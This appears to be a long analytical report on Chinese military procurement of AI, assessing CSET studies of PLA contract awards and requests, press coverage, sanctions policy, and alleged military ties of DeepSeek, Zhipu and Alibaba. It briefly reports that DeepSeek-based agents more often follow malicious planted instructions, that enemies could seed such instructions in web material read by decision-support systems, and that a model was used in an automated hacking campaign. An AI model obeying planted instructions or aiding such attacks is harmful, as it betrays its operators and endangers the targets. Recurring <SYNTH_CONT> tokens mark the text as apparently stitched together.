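The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, worth $19.8 million, and CETC won 90. Four other defence conglomerates, including NORINCO, won at least 26 each. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of public universities that work closely with the PLA, won 114 between them, including 33 won by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned enterprises or defence-affiliated research institutions. The conglomerates' research institutes alone won contracts worth $132.9 million, more than all 243 nontraditional vendors combined.

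iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20 contracts. It sold the PLA a speech processing and translation system, a decision-support system and several data-analysis projects. Most of the other nontraditional vendors are far smaller. Two-thirds of them started after 2010, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. Of the 338 repeat winners of all kinds, nearly half won exactly two contracts, and only five have their headquarters in Zhejiang, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba.

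Most of the contracts are small. In one of the larger ones the study describes, a CETC institute in Nanjing received $5.1 million to build an information system based on big data. PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed in Shanghai, got $572,622 for a data analysis and AI system and $222,111 for a simulator to train drone operators. Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

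Titles like these reveal little about how the PLA will use the product, and buyers often replace the details with the phrase "a certain". Northwestern Polytechnical, for example, received almost $700,000 to design and verify "a certain model algorithm". McFaul and colleagues have to guess at some applications, and they mark the guesses with words such as "likely" and "may". Requests for proposals contain more detail, and a companion CSET study covers them.

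A second source can sometimes fill the gap. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report on the study, matched a contract to a scientific paper. In January 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper on automated "kill webs", in which AI would direct weapons at sea and adjust as the battle changed. Six days later the military announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea. This is much stronger evidence of a military purpose than a title alone, but it doesn't show whether the university delivered a working system.

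### Ownership and secrecy

CSET's ownership data come from companies' own reports, and the study's examples show that these data can miss important ties. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership. Sichuan Tengden, which makes a combat drone for the PLA's Rocket Force, also counts as a nontraditional vendor. It was founded by a former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute and received heavy investment from two regional governments.

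McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the nontraditional vendors in their dataset almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state. Some Chinese companies have hidden such ties by masking the fusion fund's name in their shareholder reports. The dataset is therefore good evidence that the PLA buys from outside its usual conglomerates, but weaker evidence that it buys from independent private businesses.

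The missing classified contracts are a larger problem. The notices with a price total $535.5 million over two years, or about $268 million a year. China's official defence budget for 2025 was $245.2 billion, according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026), so the notices account for about 0.1 per cent of annual spending. In 2021 CSET estimated from an earlier set of contracts that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. If that is still roughly right, the newer dataset includes at most about a sixth of the PLA's AI spending.

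Unpublished contracts may have a different mix of suppliers. The PLA has usually bought its major weapons from state-owned enterprises without competition, so those enterprises would probably have a larger share of the money in a complete record. But private companies get some secret work too. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, describes Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm of 266 people with clearance for classified projects. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that performs well on a public contract may later be invited to bid for unpublished ones.

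### Growth, and whether the small suppliers are new

The study concludes that the PLA significantly expanded its purchases of AI during the two years. Some notices from January to April 2023 are missing, so the researchers compare May to December 2023 with the same months of 2024. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249. This is an increase of 20 per cent, although the report gives it as 16 per cent and also describes the eight months from May to December as seven. Their total value rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so spending grew more slowly than the number of notices.

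The correct figure makes the growth look stronger, but two partial years are weak evidence of a trend. The counts would also have risen if PLA units had begun to publish a larger share of their purchases. The dataset ends in December 2024, before the surge in DeepSeek-related tenders that Sun reports for 2025.

The nontraditional vendors may not have been new, although McFaul and colleagues call them an "emerging" class of supplier. The older CSET study examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and identified 273 suppliers, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. The two studies sort suppliers differently, so the difference between their results doesn't measure change over time. Both are consistent with the PLA having relied on small technology companies about as much in 2020 as in 2024.

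It is also unclear whether Beijing's policy led these companies to sell to the military. Many started between 2015 and 2017, while Xi was promoting military-civil fusion, but China's whole technology sector was growing quickly in those years. The study's subtitle refers to how the PLA "mobilizes" civilian AI, but the evidence better supports its CSET summary, which says it is unclear whether the fusion strategy is responsible.

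### Do private companies compete on equal terms?

The old barriers to competition seem to be falling. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they are listed as bidders, as did research institutions, while state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. McFaul and colleagues think this challenges the belief that state-owned enterprises face little competition, at least for the contracts in their dataset. They also warn that their data on losing bids are incomplete, because the notices list only the three most competitive bids.

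That omission could hide a large difference in success rates. Suppose a small company bids 20 times, makes the top three on three occasions and wins twice. The notices would show two wins from three bids, a success rate of 67 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent. A conglomerate that bid three times and won twice would appear in the notices with the same record.

The average success rates are also suspiciously high, at above 60 per cent in all three categories. If every notice listed three bidders and one winner, the average would be 33 per cent. Part of the reason must be that CSET calculated rates only for organisations that had won at least twice, which excluded unsuccessful companies. Sole-source purchases, which have no losing bidder, raise the rates further. Even if their rates were equal, the two groups could have been competing for different work, since the average state-owned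 enterprise's contract was over four times as large.

Selling to the military may still be hard for small firms. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, which summarised a South China Morning Post report of August 2026, an employee of a leading Chinese technology company complained that the military controls costs tightly and buys slowly, which makes it hard for private firms to fund long-term research. McFaul and colleagues also say that barriers to entry remain high, especially for major weapons. Their data show that small companies can win PLA contracts, but don't measure how hard those contracts were to win.

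### How the press used the study

Several reports turned cautious findings into firm ones. McFaul and colleagues wrote that their results "could indicate" some success in making the defence sector more competitive. Daily Excelsior's *China’s deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US* quoted the sentence without those two words, so CSET appeared to state as fact that China had "to some degree, succeeded in fostering competition".

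Chin wrote that the data showed the PLA drawing on universities and private companies "more systematically" than the American military. The dataset contains no American contracts, so it cannot support the comparison. The Star reprinted a South China Morning Post article that presented the study in the context of a race between the two countries to put AI into their armed forces. Award notices could help to show that China is arming itself with AI, but not that it is doing so in response to the United States, which an arms race requires.

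Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi’s parade* (2025) made the strongest claims, with a headline about "weaponized AI startups". It reported that Beijing SOUVI had received contracts for drone control and sensing software. CSET had said only that SOUVI advertises drone control systems and had won four unspecified contracts. CSET also remarked that most of these suppliers are under no American sanctions, which Defense One took to mean that China was trying to "trick consumers around the world". A simpler explanation is that Washington had not listed them, perhaps because many are small and obscure.

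State-owned enterprises won well over half of the money among the suppliers that CSET classified, so Sun's claim in *The Diplomat* that private firms are "doing most of the delivering" is wrong by value. His article also treats the 338 repeat winners as if they were all the winners. His claim is better supported for contracts involving DeepSeek's models. He cites a Jamestown Foundation analysis of several hundred tenders for such work, in which private companies won the majority.

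He also makes the best argument against measuring military strength by counting contracts. 100 Trust had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek, but in February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents. Anyone counting award notices would have recorded those contracts as progress in military AI, whether or not the company could do the work.

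CSET's researchers contributed to the bolder reading. Their article in Foreign Policy was headlined *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military*. The nontraditional vendors' share of contracts supports that headline better than their share of the money, which was a quarter. Editors often write headlines, so the researchers may not have chosen it.

### The sanctions dilemma

CSET found that the vast majority of nontraditional vendors and research institutions in its dataset were under no American sanctions. In the 2021 study, 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers were named in American export controls or sanctions. McFaul and colleagues give two reasons for concern about leaving such suppliers unrestricted. American investors and universities may be supporting the PLA without knowing it, and restrictions on the established defence companies will be less effective if the PLA can turn to other suppliers.

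Some of the suppliers have foreign connections. JOUAV, a drone maker in Sichuan that won 12 of the contracts, says it has sold products to customers in 40 countries. JOUAV and PIESAT are both listed in Shanghai. Someone who buys a surveying drone from JOUAV, or invests in the company, may not know that it supplies the Chinese military.

The dataset also shows that US export controls did not stop the PLA from buying AI from two blacklisted institutes. In December 2022 the US Commerce Department put CETC's Nanjing institute on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. The institute then won at least five AI-related contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenyang, listed in June 2022, won four. The controls may have made the institutes' work slower or more expensive, but award notices cannot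 show this. Sun points out that the owner of a small blacklisted company can also dissolve it, register a new one and carry on with the same staff.

Listing large companies avoids that problem but misses most of the suppliers that CSET found. The Pentagon's June 2026 additions to its own list of Chinese military companies included Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD, Asia Times reported. The typical nontraditional vendor in CSET's dataset is much smaller, with less than $10 million in registered capital and a few contracts.

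The hardest decision is whether to ban work with universities that sell to the military. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities for their defence ties. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it rates 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low risk. The other eight are not in its tracker. East China Normal University has a low rating, but it won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. A foreign university that relied on the tracker would have missed these contracts. But a ban on the whole university would also cut off researchers whose work has nothing to do with unmanned vehicles.

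American universities have already begun to end partnerships with Chinese universities. A House committee reported in September 2024 that federal research money had reached Chinese researchers and institutions close to the defence sector. Afterwards the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. Shanghai Jiao Tong has 15 contracts in CSET's dataset and Tsinghua has seven. Both are among the world's leading centres of AI research, so American scientists lose more by breaking with them than by breaking with a minor defence college.

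McFaul and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities. They argue that these could break up productive partnerships and weaken American science, and that the United States could isolate its own researchers if it acted without its allies. They want officials and universities to assess each case on detailed evidence. Bresnick, one of McFaul's co-authors, expected pressure for broad restrictions instead. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a quote reproduced by CSET, "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

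The preference for case-by-case assessment is sensible, but the study does not specify how many contracts, or what kind, should be enough to put a university or company on a list. Its dataset counts every contract equally, so three for training simulators would count for more than one for a kill web, although the kill web contract matters more. Case-by-case assessment also depends on the PLA continuing to publish its procurement notices where foreigners can read them. Beijing has already closed other databases, and Sun warns that military procurement records could be next.

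## What the Chinese military asks AI developers to build

The PLA's requests for proposals reveal more about what it wants to buy than its award notices do, because bidders need some description of the system. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET researchers Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They conclude that the PLA is experimenting with AI in every domain of war, from submarine hunting to propaganda, but they do not claim to know how much of this AI works.

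They picked out the AI-related documents with the same keywords, language model and broad definition that CSET had used for award notices. The model also translated the documents into English. The researchers then read a large subset and went back to the Chinese text of the requests they analysed. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies. "Request for proposals" is a loose label that covers open tenders, requests for price quotations and notices in which a unit only discloses what it intends to buy.

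Outsiders cannot check any of this against the originals. The documents are no longer online, and CSET withholds citations to individual requests because it considers them sensitive, though it invites readers to get in touch with questions. The study also gives no counts by technology or task. CSET says some requests are too vague to classify and others cover several tasks. When the study reports "many" requests about undersea targets, readers can't tell whether that means 30 or 300. CSET could still have published approximate counts with overlapping categories, or released a redacted sample. Each example is good evidence that some PLA office wanted a particular thing, but the study is weaker evidence of what the PLA wants most.

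### Commanders, submarines and satellites

A decision-support system collects information and suggests options to a commander, who still makes the decision. One PLA buyer wanted software that would sort events by time, place and circumstances and predict "the future direction of such events". Others wanted systems that draw on news, social media and business data, some of it from parts of the web that search engines do not index. One asked for a language model that would watch the internet for early signs of an epidemic. According to Probasco and colleagues, these systems matter especially to the PLA because it has little trust in its own officers' judgement.

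One request from lower down the chain of command was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Much of the difficulty would be communication. An aircraft would have to fly above about 6,000 metres to have direct radio contact with a ground controller 200 miles away, because the curve of the Earth blocks the signal to anything lower. Low-flying drones would need a relay aircraft or a satellite, which an enemy could jam or shoot down. Other buyers therefore asked for networks that let drones pass data to one another, and for algorithms that counteract jamming.

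Several requests were for software that combines data from different sensors to track ships. For submarines, the PLA wanted AI that recognises targets in sonar recordings and helps torpedoes home in on them. It also asked for predictions of underwater temperature and maps of salinity. Sound bends as it passes between layers of water, so a submarine can hide where a ship's sonar barely reaches, and a navy that can predict the layers knows better where to listen. A navy with a record of normal ocean noise can also train a model to notice unusual sounds. The researchers acknowledge that fisheries scientists need much of the same data, but they assume a military or security purpose because the buyer is the PLA. That is reasonable, though the PLA may use an ocean forecast only to keep ships out of bad weather.

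For space operations, buyers asked for algorithms that work out a satellite's orbit and detect when the satellite departs from it. The software would predict the satellite's position, compare it with sensor readings, and flag any difference. That helps an operator avoid a collision and would also help someone aim a weapon. Probasco and colleagues interpret these requests cautiously. The requests were unusually short, their Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects, and some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics without any AI. The PLA's intentions are clearer in a request for AI tools that detect and interfere with satellite communications.

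Probasco and colleagues see a pattern of countering American strengths, especially at sea and in space. This is better evidence than anything in the award notices that China is responding to the United States, as an arms race would require. It is still an inference from the type of equipment, since a sonar classifier would also be useful against Japanese submarines. Their reading of a request to test encryption methods is more speculative. The request mentioned MISTY, probably a cipher that Japan's government used until 2013, and they suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages. That is possible, but anyone testing a tool on a range of published ciphers could include an old one.

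### Deepfakes and the surveillance of people

One buyer wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library. An operator could then swap the faces in a video for faces from the library, or generate a whole scene with voices. The Pentagon's 2024 report, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), suggests why the PLA might want this. It said that Chinese military researchers had complained of having too few staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to produce convincing foreign content. Generative AI could partly make up for that shortage.

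One request was for portable deepfake systems for use inside China, in Tibet, where CSET presumes they would be used to manipulate public opinion. The PLA also wants protection from other people's deepfakes, and one buyer specified a detector with four separate models and three sets of test data. Another request, for psychological operations more generally, described a platform that would map online communities and simulate how a message spreads through them and changes opinion. The request gives no evidence on whether such a simulation can predict what real people will think.

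Much of the surveillance equipment is for guarding bases. The PLA asked for number-plate readers, fingerprint scanners, cameras that recognise faces behind masks, and systems that identify people by their gait. One buyer wanted to identify a person from a photograph taken at 60 degrees to the side, with up to 97 per cent accuracy. Another wanted storage for five million faces and five million vehicles. No one has published results showing that a supplier met these specifications.

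The requests for tools to search phones are more intrusive. One was for a tool that recovers deleted information, including cloud data from apps the owner has uninstalled, and checks WeChat and Alipay payments for signs of gambling. Another was for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people for gambling, gaming and the use of VPNs, which get around China's internet censorship. Probasco and colleagues cannot tell whether the targets are soldiers or civilians. The interest in gambling suggests they are soldiers, because debts make a soldier easier to blackmail. But the army's systems are not fully separate from those of the police, since one request was for visitor terminals that exchange data with the Ministry of Public Security's mobile police network.

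### What small budgets and short deadlines suggest

Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and many set a deadline of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying many prototypes without expecting much from each. That is plausible for something like a sonar classifier, which a small team could demonstrate in six months but could hardly install across a submarine fleet.

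Other requests look less like experiments. One buyer wanted over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of smart translation glasses, which seems more like routine purchasing. A short deadline may only mean that the products already exist. The dataset probably contains many requests of both kinds, but the proportions can't be determined without figures by category.

Many of the requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which is odd for a buyer looking for new ideas. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, yet the PLA has asked for its models. Probasco and colleagues note that the rule does not apply to every contract. An older company could also win a contract and install DeepSeek's model.

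The PLA rarely buys major weapons such as missiles and warships through open competition, so their absence from a collection of public requests is weak evidence that they don't use AI. CSET thinks the PLA publishes details about sensitive subjects, such as cyber operations and satellite tracking, to attract suppliers from outside the usual defence industry. If so, the dataset over-represents work for which the PLA needs outside help.

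### From a request to a system that works in war

At least three further steps lie between a request and a weapon that works in war, and each needs its own evidence.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An office wants a system and plans to pay for it | The published request |
| Prototype | A developer has built a version that runs | A demonstration, test results or a record that the buyer accepted delivery |
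| Fielded system | Ordinary units have it and use it | Repeat orders, training and repair contracts, regular use in exercises |
| System that works in war | It helps against an enemy who is trying to defeat it | Combat results or, failing that, exercises with realistic jamming, deception and losses |

CSET's dataset is evidence of the first stage. Even a signed contract does not prove that a prototype exists, and the contract may have gone to the wrong bidder. Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the PLA suspended four universities, including Harbin Institute of Technology, from military procurement after an investigation into bid-rigging.

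Some prototypes exist. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), the Pentagon's latest annual report on the PLA, describes Chinese companies' exhibits at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, including trucks that launch drones and a model of a two-seat fighter meant to direct unmanned aircraft. The department judged the advertised AI features to be "aspirational" or "modest". The unmanned systems China advertised as in development generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. These capabilities fall far short of one system controlling 80 aircraft, though the assessment describes 2024.

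Cyber operations have advanced furthest, moving beyond prototypes to attacks on real targets. According to the Department of Defense, hackers tied to the Chinese state had by 2024 used AI to scout networks, deceive people into giving up information and refine their commands. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes an almost fully automated hacking campaign by a group that was probably Chinese. That campaign used a model made by Anthropic, an American company, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese models can do.

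There is almost no direct evidence for the last stage, because the PLA has not fought a war in decades. For *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) sought indirect evidence by interviewing military personnel from the United States and five Asian and Pacific countries or territories who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. They describe submarine and anti-submarine warfare as a critical weakness of the Chinese navy. They also think the PLA could have serious trouble coordinating its services and finding and striking targets that are not on a list prepared in advance.

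The PLA has been asking for AI to help with these tasks. Its requests are therefore evidence of its weaknesses as well as its ambitions, and analysts are wrong to count each one as a new Chinese capability. Jones and colleagues also list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the likely effects of corruption. Such records would mislead any software that relied on them to advise a commander. The study has its own bias, because the researchers set out to find weaknesses as a counterweight to other work on the PLA, and their interviewees serve or work for governments that may have to fight it. The researchers do not dispute that the PLA has improved in almost every area.

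Even wartime use can be hard to interpret. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude models helped the American military choose targets in Iran in 2026, when American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is evidence that the system was fielded, but to judge how well it worked, we would also need to know how many of the targets were correct and how many the military would have found without it. The United States has trouble with the earlier steps too. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds that military AI software is easier to build and scale than autonomous drones but still runs into technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems.

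### What Chinese experts doubted, and what has changed

Some of the most sceptical assessments of the PLA's AI come from China. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and future war, 59 of which discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 had different authors or gave no affiliation.

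The authors thought AI offered China a rare chance to catch up with the United States militarily, but many feared it was still behind. They doubted that the PLA could keep its networks secure, or its communications working, in a major war. They complained about the PLA's data collection and management, sensors, technical standards and testing methods. Many did not think AI was trustworthy enough to use in combat. They worried that an unreliable system might kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops, or start or escalate a war.

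Because criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of a problem. If an author called for better sensors, he recorded sensors as a weakness. This is a sensible way to read censored writing, but it can overstate the problems, since an engineer who wants research money has a reason to call for more research. Censorship would have the opposite effect by keeping the worst complaints out of print. Bresnick does not claim that the authors were right, and some had no access to secret programmes.

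Much of what they described is now out of date. The articles end in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and Chinese language models have improved greatly since then. By January 2024 China had more than 359 satellites for intelligence and surveillance, over three times as many as in 2018, so it has much more data for its models. In 2024 it reorganised its information forces and put a new Information Support Force directly under the Central Military Commission. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence.

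The organisational problems seem harder to fix. More satellite images do not help much if the services can't share them, or if nobody has labelled the ships in them. In a March 2026 RAND paper, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues still named integration as the key to the PLA's goals for AI. The requests of 2023 and 2024 cover many of the same subjects as the old complaints, including secure networks and merging data from different sensors. They are evidence that the PLA was spending money on these problems, but not that it had solved them.

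Language models may have made the problem of trust worse. Remler cites CAISI's 2025 finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Some of the decision-support systems that the PLA requested would read large amounts of material from the open web, where an enemy could plant such instructions. Newer Chinese models may resist them better. Bresnick's work does not cover what Chinese officers now say about this in their journals, because it relied on a copy of the CNKI database made in March 2023. Foreign access to the database has since become much harder.

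### How the Pentagon and CNAS read the evidence

The summary of the Pentagon's report is more alarming than its pages on AI. The summary says that China is still accelerating its development of military AI and expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In the pages on AI, the Department of Defense says that the PLA is still working out its theory and doctrine for AI-based warfare. It describes language models as useful for writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. It also describes conferences, research funds and state laboratories through which the PLA could adopt private companies' advances. The department says these give the PLA "an opportunity", which is not evidence that the PLA has taken it.

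Remler wants analysts to ask what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, not how far they are behind. This is the right approach for hacking, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. It is harder to apply to command and planning, because nobody has published the level of capability a model would need.

Remler relies instead on tests of software engineering. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model completes tasks using a computer's command line, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 56.2 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.2 (54) but behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (65). He concludes that such models are good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but too immature for wider military use. The scores show that GLM-5 is a capable model, but not that it can judge which of two blurred shapes is a missile launcher or when an enemy is bluffing.

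Remler also overstates what CSET's award data covers. According to *Red Lines*, vendors without reported state ownership made up 70 per cent of all entities that won AI contracts. CSET's figure covers only suppliers that won at least two contracts, a minority of the winners. Remler uses the figure to suggest that China's AI developers are increasingly implicated in military-civil fusion. But most of these vendors are small companies that can use an open-weight model without the developer's involvement.

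He and the Pentagon hold similar views on battlefield weapons. He points out that large models need too much power for a weapon's onboard computers, a missile moves too fast to wait for an answer over a network, and AI performs poorly with jamming and damaged sensors. He considers these engineering and bureaucratic problems rather than fundamental limits, and expects smaller models to help with some of them. He is probably right about the engineering, but the PLA could take much longer to build trust in AI and fit it into an existing chain of command than to shrink a model.

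### What CSET recommends

Probasco and colleagues want the United States to protect its advantages at sea and in space by investing in ways to hide from Chinese sensors, deceive them and withstand attacks. They recommend better tools for detecting deepfakes, faster military purchasing and continued limits on exports of advanced chips, since the PLA has asked for American designs. They also propose that Washington talk to Beijing about decision-support systems, the only one of these recommendations that would be out of place in a more alarmed report.

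They worry that software might misread a signal. Suppose the United States moves an aircraft carrier to reassure an ally. A Chinese system trained on news reports and past crises might classify the move as preparation for an attack and recommend raising the alert level. American software could then classify the higher alert as a threat, and commanders on both sides would have less time to notice the mistake. Probasco and colleagues do not expect a binding agreement, but think talks could eventually produce norms and minimum technical standards.

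None of the six recommendations in *Red Lines* involves talking to Beijing. Most are about learning more, through faster public assessments of Chinese models, classified testing and monthly meetings with allies. Remler calls people who favour cooperation with China on shared AI risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power, whatever the merits of their position on narrow technical questions. But keeping a decision-support system from misreading a crisis is a fairly narrow technical question, and the Chinese writers Bresnick studied worried about the same kind of accident.

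Persuading the PLA to hold talks may be harder than finding a topic for them. In November 2024 it turned down a meeting with the American defence secretary, and late that year it ignored a request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a call. The Department of Defense believes that Beijing grants and cancels military contacts to reward or punish Washington. The department still plans to open more channels to the PLA, focusing on strategic stability and preventing escalation, and decision-support systems would fit that agenda.

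## When a Chinese technology company counts as military: DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba

Some PLA buyers now name the language model they want, and their procurement notices have mentioned DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. American officials or lawmakers have accused all three companies of ties to the Chinese military. Such a tie might be anything from an army office downloading a free model to a company's engineers building tools for military hackers.

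### Five kinds of tie

A developer's tie to the military is weakest when the army downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. The developer earns nothing and may never find out. Under a reseller's contract, someone has to install and adapt the model, but the developer may still have no part in it. In a direct sale, the developer knows who its customer is and gets paid. Joint work with a military unit is a closer tie, because the developer can then supply skills or unreleased models that the army couldn't download.

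The state might also order a company to help. Beijing may or may not use this power, and it applies to every company in China, so it is not a basis for treating DeepSeek differently from any other Chinese company.

| Tie | What the developer does | Public evidence on the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Publishes the model | PLA requests naming DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM |
| Reseller's contract | Possibly nothing more | Contracts to install DeepSeek, won by 100 Trust and others |
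| Direct sale | Supplies the army for money | An unnamed American official's claim about DeepSeek |
| Joint work | Helps a unit with its tasks | Reported visits to Zhipu; a leaked memo about Alibaba |
| Legal order | Whatever the state demands | Laws that apply to all Chinese companies |

### DeepSeek and Qwen in procurement notices

Two House committees published a joint report on Chinese models in November 2026, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the military records they cited. In January a PLA buyer wanted servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with both DeepSeek and Qwen. In May another asked for comments on a plan to run four families of Chinese models on an internal network with no internet access, to write software and power AI agents. A notice of 2 July was for medical work, such as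 drafting patients' records and assisting with clinical decisions. On 10 July a buyer specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where soldiers train on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

None of this requires help from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Airbnb told the same committees that it ran customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support, and that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. If Airbnb can use Qwen without dealing with Alibaba, so can the PLA. Either DeepSeek or Qwen would have met the requirements of the medical notice, which suggests that the buyer wanted a capable model and cared little who made it. The committees did not name any real operation that relied on DeepSeek.

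DeepSeek's licence for its early models forbade military use "in any way". In January 2025 it released R1, the model that made it famous abroad, under the MIT licence, which has no such clause. It probably made the change for commercial reasons, since software companies like the MIT licence for its simplicity. A ban would have been hard to enforce against the army anyway. Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models even though Meta's licence prohibits military use.

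Resellers make money by installing these free models for customers. 100 Trust, the private company that won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts before the army banned it for falsified bids, builds its systems mainly on Huawei's processors. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* attributes the success of companies like it to fast installation, since their competitors can all get the same model. 100 Trust also has significant contracts with the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of rockets and missiles, so it is clearly a military supplier. This evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek is one too, because the army pays 100 Trust for the installation and DeepSeek may not know who the customer is.

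Researchers can also use DeepSeek without a reseller. A team at Xi'an Technological University built a system on DeepSeek that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The team thought military planners would need 48 hours to do the same. The result is not evidence that the assessments were good or that the team had a deal with DeepSeek.

### Claims of direct help

The case that DeepSeek directly helps the army rests mostly on one anonymous source. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, and said the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutes. The mentions could just as well refer to downloaded models or contracts with resellers. Providing services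 to an institute would be a much stronger tie, but the official produced no contract, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

Alibaba faces a more serious accusation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States, along with access to customers' data. The newspaper could not verify the claims. Alibaba called them completely false, and the Chinese embassy in Washington also rejected them. If the memo is accurate, Alibaba belongs near the top of the scale, but because of its cloud business rather than its Qwen models.

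### Zhipu's visitors

The House committees say people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. IANS notes that the report did not describe what the visitors discussed.

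In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" usually means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough for a higher level of confidence. The annex on Zhipu is at most one page long, according to the table of contents in the House Homeland Security Committee's copy of the report. There is also a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

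The bureau could have downloaded GLM without visiting Zhipu, so the visitors presumably wanted something more, such as advice on adapting the model or access to an unreleased one. That makes a visit more interesting than another procurement notice. But the visits could also have been sales meetings that led nowhere or inspections that Zhipu could not refuse. The visits justify an investigation, especially because American government testers called Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, though they do not establish that Zhipu has done any work for the bureau.

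The other public evidence against Zhipu is weaker. In October 2024 a military buyer wanted GLM models for an office network, where it could adapt them for local use. This would involve only a download or, at most, a contract with a reseller. EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report about a project that four Zhipu founders joined and an institute called CGTRI partly funded. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, says the institute has "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency separate from the PLA. MI5's alert did not mention Zhipu or the project. The founders may not have known about the institute's ties, since scientists often know little about their funders' other activities.

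The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The listing does not stop people in the United States from downloading the company's GLM models.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

American law defines a Chinese military company by different criteria from the five ties above. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 requires the Pentagon to name the "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. It must update the list at least once a year until the end of 2030, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains.

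A company can qualify because the PLA owns or controls it, because it acts on the PLA's behalf, or because it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the Chinese defence industrial base. The law gives several grounds for calling a company a contributor, and a company could meet some of them without selling anything to the PLA. The grounds include receiving state help through military-industrial science programmes, holding a military production licence, being based in a military-civil fusion zone, advertising on a military procurement platform, and being affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

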